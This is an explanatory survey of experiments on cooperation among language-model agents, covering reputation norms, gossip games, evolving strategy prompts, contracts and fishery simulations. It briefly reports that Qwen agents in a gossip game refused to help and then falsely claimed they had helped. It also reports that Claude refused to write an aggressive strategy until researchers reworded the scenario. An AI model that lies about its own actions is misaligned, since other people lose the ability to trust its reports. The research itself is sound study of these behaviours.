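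GPT-4o does worse than its closeness to simple standing would suggest. It approves of a fifth of refusals to help recipients in good standing, so free-riders often keep a good reputation and continue to receive help. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge encounters with bad recipients in roughly similar ways, but Gemini approves of 25% of refusals to help good recipients and Phi-4 only 3%, and their rules lead to very different levels of cooperation. Designers checking a model's judging rule should probably start with how it judges refusals to help good recipients, even though that case looks the least controversial.

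### Changing the rule with one more sentence

For four of the models, Pires and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt. In one version, they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help in future and that "our goal is to maximize cooperation". All four models moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping someone in bad standing rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%.

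That is the wrong direction if everyone shares the same opinions, because image scoring sustains much less cooperation than stern judging. Pires and colleagues did not run the altered rules through the population model, so the long-run effect is an inference from their results for the standard rules. But it looks as if a model told to maximise cooperation may simply approve of cooperative acts rather than choose the rule that produces the most of them.

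A second instruction asked the model whether the opinion clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged the opposite. It cut Gemini's approval of refusing to help bad recipients to 30% and Phi-4's from 53% to 37%. The other two instructions had less consistent effects. Asking the model what it would have done in the donor's place raised Phi-4's approval of these refusals to 84% but slightly lowered Gemini's. Asking what would happen if everyone judged as it did led Llama 3.1 8B to condemn nearly everyone, and its approval of donors who helped a *good* recipient fell from 85% to 2%. A population that followed those verdicts would have almost no good recipients left to help. Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed under any of the four instructions.

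Newer models seem to respond better when the prompt mentions that refusing can be justified. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person game. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models judged much as in image scoring. They approved of more refusals when told that the aim was to sustain cooperation while resisting free-riders, and that defection was sometimes acceptable. The shift was largest when both of the other players were in bad standing. With one good and one bad co-player, the models approved of refusing only in a minority of cases, although under Wei and colleagues' theory a good player should refuse there too. Pires and colleagues used different games and models, so the results can't be compared cleanly, but telling models that refusal is sometimes acceptable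 looks more promising than telling them the goal.

### What if agents disagree about someone's standing?

The figures of 96% and 75% assume that everyone holds the same opinion of each player. Agents that keep their own records may disagree about a player, and stern judging is especially vulnerable to such disagreement.

Suppose two observers watch the same encounter but have opposite opinions of the recipient. Under image scoring they still agree about the donor, because the recipient's reputation doesn't count. Under simple standing they disagree only if the donor refuses to help. Under stern judging they disagree whatever the donor does, and when that donor later becomes a recipient, they will disagree about the next donor too.

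Under stern judging, small errors are enough to make observers disagree widely. Suppose two observers begin in complete agreement and each independently gets 1% of verdicts wrong. After 17 verdicts on each player, they will disagree about roughly a quarter of the population. The share keeps rising towards one half, which is how often two coin tosses differ. Under image scoring, disagreement stays at about 2%.

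The population model supports this. Llama 3.3 70B's rule performed best of the 21 when opinions were shared, but produced almost no cooperation when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, sustained moderate cooperation in both cases. So instructing models to maximise cooperation, which moves them towards image scoring, could reduce cooperation in a population with a central reputation record and increase it in one without. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a more general theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when individuals' opinions are statistically independent.

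Gossip is the obvious remedy for disagreement. Pires and colleagues model it as a series of events in which one random player adopts another's opinions. In a population of 100, a hundred such events cut disagreement to about 37% of its earlier level, and three hundred cut it to 5%. They report cooperation levels only for no gossip and unlimited gossip, so it isn't clear how much gossip stern judging needs to work.

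Shared opinions don't guarantee a good outcome either. Wei and colleagues note that in the two-player version of these games, a population's long-run level of good standing doesn't depend on its starting level, but some three-player versions have a tipping point. If too few players begin in good standing, those in bad standing rarely meet the partners they need to redeem themselves, and almost everyone ends up in bad standing. This happened under 12 of the 128 most robust combinations of norm and strategy, and only when observers wrongly condemned players much more often than they wrongly approved of them.

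### Self-interested agents that gossip

In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, language models play the game themselves, without a rule for judging one another. The recipient picks one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, for each public message about a donor.

Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts that self-interested agents could cooperate if the game goes on indefinitely, recipients report what donors did, and agents care enough about the future. If the game has a known last round, nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If the game goes on indefinitely but news of a refusal never spreads, agents can refuse without consequence.

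Let γ be the weight an agent puts on a payoff one round later, c the payoff it loses by helping and b the payoff it gains by being helped. An agent that alternates between giving and receiving help can expect −c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²) if it keeps helping, and nothing if it refuses and one refusal ends all future help. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γ is at least c/b. In the experiment, c = 1 and b = 5, so the threshold is 0.2.

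The proof fails to cover one case, in which its strategy has the same weakness as image scoring. Under that strategy, agents refuse to help anyone with a reported refusal, and recipients report every refusal. An agent that refuses a known defector therefore gets a bad report itself, and would do better to help the defector. Agents could avoid this by not counting justified refusals, as in simple standing. Even where cooperation is stable, universal refusal is stable too, because gossip has no effect if everyone ignores it, so the theory shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

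In the experiment, nine agents played 36 rounds in which every pair met once. The table gives the share of encounters in which the donor helped, averaged over five runs. The weight on the future was 0.99 throughout.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0/1 signal, meaning not given | 0/1 signal, meaning given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
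| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The "indefinite" games also stopped after 36 rounds, but the agents didn't know they would. For six of the eight models, telling agents when the game would end cut cooperation from at least 60% to 2% or less. When the end was known, the prompts also told agents to reason backwards from it, which leads directly to refusing to cooperate, so the stated length may not explain the whole drop.

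Some models followed the incentives much more closely than others. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the weight on the future to 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek's reasoning model never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time. GPT-4o Mini always helped, so its cooperation evidently doesn't depend on calculations about reputation. This may make it reliable among friends but easy for strangers to exploit.

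In the last two columns of the table, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1. Telling everyone that 1 signals approval and 0 a warning raised o4-mini's cooperation from 20% to 99%. This minimal norm doesn't specify which acts deserve a 1, but it lets a donor expect others to understand the signal. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that written gossip works better than signals with a known meaning, since four models cooperated less with the signals. That evidence is weaker because, with five runs each, none of the four drops is much larger than its standard error.

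Other experiments are less favourable to reputation. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation was significantly less effective than letting the same agents meet repeatedly, and giving agents richer information about a partner's past did slightly more harm than good. Its agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The agents in *SODE* (2026) behaved more as the theory assumes, generally cooperating more with partners who had higher scores. A judging rule can only work if agents act on its judgments, and whether a model does so sensibly seems to depend on how the prompt presents a partner's standing.

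Zhu and colleagues' public log gives agents less room to disagree, because they all read the same messages and only one agent reports on each encounter. The researchers came closer to testing disagreement by also letting donors post their own accounts, true or false. DeepSeek's reasoning model still helped every time and o4-mini 94% of the time. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% for LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi and from 69% to zero for Qwen, whose donors often refused and then claimed to have helped. One Qwen donor explained in the first round that other agents might not know which of two conflicting reports to believe, since there was no track record to check.

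## Telling agents to be selfish or collective, then letting users copy the winners

Most people who set up an AI assistant are more likely to describe an attitude in a word or two, such as "selfish" or "considerate", than to write a rule for judging other agents. The model has to work out what that attitude means. How the group fares depends on the strategies models write under each attitude, and on which attitudes users keep once they see who earned more. Willis and colleagues began studying this in January 2025 with agents that met in pairs, and cooperation did fairly well. In 2026, Willis and colleagues put agents into groups of 4 or 64 and let their users copy one another. Cooperation almost disappeared in the large groups.

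### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The strategies were in plain English, and GPT-4o turned them into short programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the worked example (3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection). Each simulated agent had one attitude and picked one of that attitude's 25 programs at random before every match.

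When asked for a neutral strategy, the models wrote programs that behaved almost identically to the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suspect this is a by-product of training models to act on human values. Both kinds of program usually opened with cooperation, then roughly mirrored the opponent, and they cooperated with each other in almost every round. Aggressive programs usually opened with defection. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could share or hide their findings, until the researchers changed the characters to commercial engineers.

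Such stories were one of three prompt styles. The plain style described the game directly. The self-critique style had the model criticise and rewrite its plain-style strategy. The story style disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, then asked the model to adapt its answer to the game.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* repeated the design with four newer models and 500 runs per setting instead of 100. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over a population of twelve under the copying process described earlier. If earnings had no effect on copying, they would take over in 33% of runs when four agents start out aggressive and in 67% when eight do.

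| Model | Plain prompt, 4 of 12 aggressive | Plain prompt, 8 of 12 aggressive | Self-critique, 8 of 12 aggressive | Story, 8 of 12 aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 49% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 50% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 59% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 28% | 46% |

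Aggression was usually a handicap, even for a majority. GPT-4o's 66% is the clearest exception, and the payoffs explain it. Its aggressive agents earned 1.81 points a round against each other and about 2.2 against everyone else. The other agents earned 1.55 against aggressive opponents and 3 among themselves. When eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, each aggressive agent faces seven aggressive opponents and four others, and averages 1.94. Each of the other agents faces eight aggressive opponents and three others, and also averages 1.94. This starting mix is therefore almost exactly at GPT-4o's tipping point. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, aggressive agents in the same mix average 1.51 and the others about 1.86, so the mix is well inside the basin of cooperation.

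These figures assume agents always carry out the move they intend. Both studies also ran matches in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping. From a balanced start, these errors made aggressive takeovers more common for every newer model and prompt style. From an aggressive majority, takeovers happened in 52% to 77% of runs. Willis and colleagues think errors make mild exploitation easier to get away with, because an agent can no longer be sure that a sudden defection was deliberate.

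Both studies warn about self-critique, which appears to be the most dangerous prompt style. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59%, but it also made aggressive agents more cooperative with each other. Two of Claude's aggressive agents earned 1.00 points a round from each other under the plain prompt, which is constant mutual defection, and 2.43 after self-critique. If cooperative and neutral populations earn about 3 points a round, the average over all runs is roughly 2.8 with the plain prompt and 2.7 with self-critique, so the populations ended up almost as well off.

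The newer study has a flaw that the 2025 study avoided. Each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so a model could look less cooperative because it programmed badly. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) fixed this by using GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies of four Chinese models. With the plain prompt and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents took over in 17% of runs for Kimi K2.5, 19% for Qwen3-Max, 37% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 45% for GLM-5.1. Models therefore differ even when the same model writes the code. Recoding a tenth of the strategies with DeepSeek changed the aggressive share by at most 4 percentage points when the population started balanced, but in five of twelve settings it changed whether cooperative or neutral agents won most often, so differences between those two attitudes probably mean little.

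All 500 runs of a setting draw on the same 75 strategies, so adding runs can't show how much the results depend on that set. The first version of the newer study used incomplete sets of 21 and 7 strategies for two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt styles. With complete sets, the number of settings in which cooperative agents won most often rose from nine to ten out of twelve. To find out how a model usually behaves under a given attitude, researchers would need several independent sets of strategies and many runs of each.

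### Three games for larger groups

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a partner that defected without hurting anyone else. In the 2026 games by Willis and colleagues, each player learns only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so any retaliation also hurts the cooperators. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies, again as descriptions that they then turned into code.

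This time the experiment used two attitudes, each with four synonyms so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. The collective words were "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and the selfish words were "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". Each of the three models wrote 128 strategies for each word in each of three games, 9,216 in total. Every game lasts 20 rounds. Below, n is the number of players and c is the number who cooperate in a round.

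In the public goods game, each of the n players receives 2c/n, where c is the number who contribute, and players who don't contribute also keep 1. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

In the collective-risk game, every player receives 2 if at least half the group contributes and nothing otherwise, and a defector again keeps 1. The group does best when exactly half contribute, which gives an average of 2.5, and any further contribution is wasted. The worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, because nearly half the players then give up their 1 and the group receives nothing in return.

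The common pool game has a stock S, such as a forest, that starts at 4n, where n is the number of players. A player who holds back takes S/(2n), and one who doesn't takes twice as much. If c players hold back, the remainder is R = Sc/(2n), which then grows by 2R(1 − R/4n), up to a maximum stock of 4n. If everyone holds back, each player takes 2 units a round and the stock fully recovers. If nobody does, each player takes 4 units in the first round and nothing is left for the other 19 rounds. By these formulas, the stock can last indefinitely only if more than two thirds of the players hold back.

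### How models interpret an attitude

Before letting strategies compete, Willis and colleagues tested each one against all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player game with seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68% of situations, GPT's in 67% and Gemini's in 39%. Their selfish strategies cooperated in 8%, 9% and 14%, respectively. Gemini's typical collective strategy kept cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's did so if at least one had. These are close to the strict and lenient rules in the earlier four-player example, where one defector could end all cooperation only under the strict rule.

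For each model, Willis and colleagues then mixed collective and selfish strategies in every proportion in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws per mix. They measured welfare efficiency, which is the group's total reward rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

In the public goods game, welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective agents fell to around 40%. In all-selfish GPT groups it came close to the minimum, meaning that almost every agent defected in every round. Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative of any model's, but its selfish strategies were the most cooperative. They were much more likely to open with cooperation, so Gemini's groups kept fairly high welfare even when every agent was selfish.

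The order changed in the other games. In the collective-risk game, Claude needed only about 40% collective strategies for high welfare, GPT about 45% and Gemini about 50%. Mostly collective groups did worse than evenly mixed ones because too many agents contributed. In the common pool game, Claude's and GPT's collective groups did well at every size. Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix, but in groups of 64 it reached only 50% even when all the strategies were collective, a failure that a developer testing only small groups would have missed.

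### 512 users who copy one another

In the last experiment, 512 simulated users each have an assistant with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, random groups form until every assistant has played four games. Each user then looks at one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude under the imitation formula given earlier, with β, the weight on earnings, set to 1. A user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Any user whose model or attitude changes gets a new strategy from the set for the new combination.

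Each run lasts 2,000 generations, and Willis and colleagues did 100 runs for each game and group size. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations.

| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
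| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, these percentages mean that the average player gets 1.65 points a round in groups of 4 and 1.04 in groups of 64, compared with 1 if everyone defected. In the common pool game, the corresponding totals over all 20 rounds are about 39 and 10 units.

The 23% for the collective-risk game is a complete failure, since a group of 64 in which everyone always defects scores 24%. Universal defection scores above zero because the zero point is a worse case, in which 31 players contribute and fall one short. In groups of four, universal defection scores 14%, so the 57% there is a real success.

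Selfish GPT strategies made up 80% of the population in large collective-risk groups and 65% in large public goods groups. This is surprising because in the prisoner's dilemma, aggressive strategies from the same model earned barely more than 1 point a round under the plain prompt and took over only 2% of balanced populations. Part of the reason must be that players in a pair can retaliate against the defector alone. The instruction also changed from aggressive to selfish. An aggressive agent may defect even when this loses it future cooperation, while a selfish one has reason to defect only when it gains. Because the wording differed between the studies, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from group size.

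### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to group selection. If half of all agents are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely collective, while a group of 64 almost never will be. Members of an all-collective group may earn so much that others copy them, even if collective agents do badly in mixed groups.

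One of the paper's checks suggests that lucky groupings aren't the main cause. When every assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, luck had more chance to average out, but welfare in groups of four hardly changed (63%, 57% and 90% in the three games). This makes sense at β = 1, where the chance of copying rises almost linearly with the payoff gap, so lucky and unlucky groupings largely cancel out anyway.

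A simpler explanation is that each agent has more influence in a small group. In a group of four, an agent is one of the three opponents that every other player watches, so its cooperation can often keep conditional cooperators cooperating. In a group of 64, it is one of 63, and its choice will rarely be enough to change another player's behaviour.

How much a player loses by cooperating also depends on group size. In the public goods game, the multiplier is always 2, so a player in a group of n gets back 2/n of each unit it contributes. That is 0.50 in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss per unit rises from 0.50 to about 0.97. Comparing group sizes therefore changes both the number of players and the temptation to defect.

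Researchers could separate the effects of group size and the return on a contribution by raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64, so that a contributor again gets back half a unit. The reverse test is impossible because a return of 0.03 in a group of four would need a multiplier of 1/8, and contributions would then destroy value. *Coopshift* (2026) cites 1988 experiments in which Isaac and Walker varied group size and return separately with human participants. No one seems to have done this yet with the strategies from Willis and colleagues.

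The collective-risk game is a cleaner test of group size, because a player always gives up 1 point to contribute and gains 2 if the group succeeds. Group size changes the chance that one player's contribution decides the outcome. If every other player contributes half the time, that chance is 37.5% in a group of 4 and about 10% in a group of 64, so giving up 1 point brings an expected 0.75 or 0.20 points in return. Welfare still collapsed in the larger groups, so size seems to matter beyond the shrinking return in the public goods formula. This distinction may matter little for deployed assistants, because the benefit of one assistant's restraint on a shared online service is spread over all users, and more users would normally mean a smaller return for each.

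The results also depend on how strongly users respond to earnings (β). A user copies a peer who earns more by the largest possible margin 56% of the time at β = 0.25, 73% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 4. Each cell below shows welfare efficiency, with the share of collective users in brackets.

| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% (53%) | 65% (40%) | 49% (18%) |
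| Public goods, 64 | 19% (23%) | 4% (11%) | 1% (4%) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67% (26%) | 57% (18%) | 56% (24%) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% (24%) | 23% (9%) | 24% (3%) |
| Common pool, 4 | 83% (61%) | 91% (56%) | 94% (12%) |
| Common pool, 64 | 24% (36%) | 15% (19%) | 8% (6%) |

Small groups do better in every row and column, so the main conclusion holds. But the share of collective users does not reliably predict welfare. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection almost eliminated collective users, yet welfare rose to a nearly ideal 94%, because selfish Gemini strategies made up 87% of the population and happen to manage the stock well in small groups.

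Real users also stick with brands, face switching costs, and care about things other than payoffs. Willis and colleagues leave these factors out. They present their results as a warning about where copying leads and do not predict how quickly this would happen.

### Contracts, mediators and other changes to the game

If users abandon collective instructions whenever selfish ones earn more, a designer can try to change the game so that selfish agents gain by cooperating. *CoopEval* tests this idea with agents that run on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all instructed to maximise their own points. The agents play four social dilemmas, first without added mechanisms and then with them.

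One mechanism is a contract, in which players agree in advance to pay one another depending on what they do. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

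Another mechanism is a mediator, which chooses moves for players who delegate to it. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating to this mediator never earns a player less than defecting, and it earns more when the other player delegates too. In *CoopEval*, the agents write the contracts and mediators themselves, then vote on which to use.

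The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff under universal defection and 1 is the payoff under universal cooperation. "After selection" means after 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs gained a larger share of the population.

| Mechanism | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
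| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |

The selection test was impossible for reputation because partners change every round, so there is no fixed payoff for one model against another. Selection helped cooperation under the other three mechanisms, although it had harmed cooperation in the large groups of Willis and colleagues. Under these mechanisms, selection mainly removed models that used them badly. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a good mediator and scored only 0.24 in that condition, so it lost ground to models that delegated.

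This is good evidence that a mechanism can keep cooperation going among agents that care only about their own points, which a collective instruction cannot do. It doesn't show that the same mechanisms would get groups of 64 to cooperate. The games in *CoopEval* had two or three players, and a contributor in its public goods game got back half of each unit contributed, as in Willis and colleagues' groups of four. A contract also works only if everyone accepts it and someone enforces it, which is hard to arrange among anonymous assistants that cannot negotiate. Repetition alone isn't enough in large groups, since Willis and colleagues' games already lasted 20 rounds. In theory, universal defection remains stable under all of these mechanisms, so agents that start out distrustful could stay that way.

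### Do agents adjust while they play?

The programs in the Willis studies respond to what other players do, but they follow rules fixed in advance. A model that chooses its move each round could in principle respond more flexibly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models this way in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the total falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

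If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so the group gains from reaching the target only when p is above one half. When p is zero, contributors lose what they give and nobody benefits.

Four of the five models nevertheless contributed when there was no risk, and four contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level. The original prompt didn't give the player a goal. Huynh and colleagues also tried a neutrally worded prompt saying that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average amount each player contributed over a whole game when all players were copies of the same model.

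| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little at zero risk, so the stated goal caused most of the drop. The goal stopped Claude and Gemini from giving money away at zero risk, but they still paid about 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, when paying nothing would have left them with 36 on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay at 10% risk, so the contributions at zero risk are stronger evidence of a fixed habit. When Huynh and colleagues separately asked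 Claude, Gemini and GPT which choice would earn more, they usually answered correctly at both low and high risk, yet they contributed the same amount in the game.

The models responded to other players, but rarely in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted players who always gave nothing, always gave 2, always gave 4 or copied the group. The model played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best play was the equal share it tended to give anyway. Claude and Gemini almost completely stopped contributing once the outcome was certain, while Qwen and Grok each wasted another 11 to 12 units after the target was out of reach.

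Strategies that work among copies of the same model can fail when different models play together. Gemini's groups always reached the target by giving exactly 2 units each round, which left no margin for error. Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude agents tended to contribute slightly more than necessary and could make up the shortfall.

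Huynh and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate a population that copies successful models. In a population of six, all agents play in the same group, and the one that contributes least earns the most. Selection therefore favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixes into random groups of six, agents also compete with members of other groups, and selection favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk. Selection switched from Qwen to Gemini once the population reached seven or eight, although the favoured model could change again under weak selection or when one of the five models was missing.

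A larger population helped cooperation here, while Willis and colleagues found that larger groups harmed it. These results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six players and varied only how many other agents each player competed with. Users who compare their assistant only with others in the same group will tend to copy free-riders. If they also look at other groups, they can see that groups full of free-riders do badly. Huynh and colleagues cite a June 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues with a similar result. Cooperation collapsed when prompts spread through individual success but lasted when they spread through the success of whole groups.

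## A shared fishery: starting beliefs, voted rules and a hint

In the common pool game of Willis and colleagues, each assistant could only hold back or take double. Agents that share a fishery can usually choose any catch, and the fish they leave in the lake one month determine how many they can catch the next. A group can therefore ruin its future catches in the first month, before its members have talked. Researchers have used simulated fisheries to test how much agents' initial beliefs matter, whether a hint about overfishing helps, and whether agents can adopt better rules by voting.

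### How a lake recovers or collapses

The best-known simulated fishery is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, whatever they have left doubles, up to that limit. If S is the stock at the start of the month and H is the group's total catch, then

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (S − H)).

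The stock holds steady or grows as long as the agents catch no more than half of it. From a full lake, each of the five can take 10 tons a month forever. From a lake that starts at 80 tons, the same catch ends in collapse, while a smaller one lets the lake recover:

| Start of month | Stock if each agent takes 6 tons | Stock if each agent takes 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 |
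| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 |

For any fixed total catch H, the fish stock grows to the lake's capacity if it starts above 2H and shrinks to zero if it starts below.

The dilemma arises because everyone shares the loss from overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. If all five then take only 6 tons each the next month, the lake fills up again. Compared with taking 10 tons in both months, the greedy agent has gained 6 tons and each of the others has lost 4.

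### GovSim and the hint

In GovSim, each agent privately chooses how much fish to catch, then sees what everyone took and discusses it with the others before the fish breed again. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and the game ends after 12 months. Piatti and colleagues also used the same mathematics for two other scenarios, a sheep pasture and a polluted river. They ran each of 15 models five times in each scenario, with instructions meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

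Most models ran the resource down within the first month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. The number of successful runs fell to 5 of 15 when a greedy newcomer joined four established agents after three months. Conversation helped, since the more successful models overused the resource by 22% when they couldn't talk.

Models have improved since then but haven't solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used a similar lake with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Without special rules, the lake lasted 12 rounds in 72.5% of 40 runs.

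Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents in their 2024 study were failing to work out the consequences of their catches. When they asked models to choose a catch in isolation, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer.

They therefore added a hint to each agent's memory that if everyone took more than a certain amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month." The simulation calculates this amount from the current stock, and it is 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

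On average, the hint lengthened survival by 4 months and raised an agent's total catch by 29 tons, out of a possible 120. These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test, and two cases that had already reached 12 months without the hint.

### Did the hint work again?

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation in their *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per setting and some additional models. The table shows how many months the lake's fish stock lasted on average.

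| Model | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The hint again lengthened survival by a few months on average, but almost none of the models had a gain close to that average. The weakest gained little, the strongest survived without it, and several in between went from collapsing almost immediately to lasting a full 12 months. Three runs are enough to establish a change that large, but not to say much about Mistral or the larger Qwen model, whose results varied a lot from run to run.

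It is less clear that the hint works because of universalization. It combines the idea of everyone acting alike with the safe catch limit, which many models of the time couldn't calculate. GPT-4o's results suggest that the limit matters. Without the hint, its agents kept the fishery from collapsing but were overcautious and caught only 71 tons each. With the hint, they caught 116. The increase is more likely to come from knowing the safe limit, since a moral appeal for restraint shouldn't make agents fish more.

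A number in the prompt can also influence models' choices when there is no good reason to follow it. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a single decision about how much to take from a shared resource, with a value already filled in. On average, the models' choices moved towards each of the six values tested, including one that no analysis of the game would recommend. How far they moved depended heavily on the wording, and they moved less when the prompt reminded the models that they could pick any number they preferred.

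Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some agents only the number and others only the question "What if everybody did this?" *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a project of the Centre for Human Progress, a research and advocacy organisation, has begun the second part of this work. It plans to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test which mechanisms from human societies help populations of agents cooperate. It has not yet reported results for a fishery.

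The hint changes during the game, unlike most of the starting text in earlier experiments, because the simulation recalculates the safe catch every month. These updates may be essential, since a fixed hint of 10 tons each would be correct for a full lake, but following it would destroy the 80-ton lake in the first table.

### One overfisher or two

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in the same group, without the hint. DeepSeek-V3's agents fish sustainably on their own, while GPT-4o Mini's agents each take 20 tons in the first month and empty the lake.

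| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o Mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o Mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o Mini | 1.3 |

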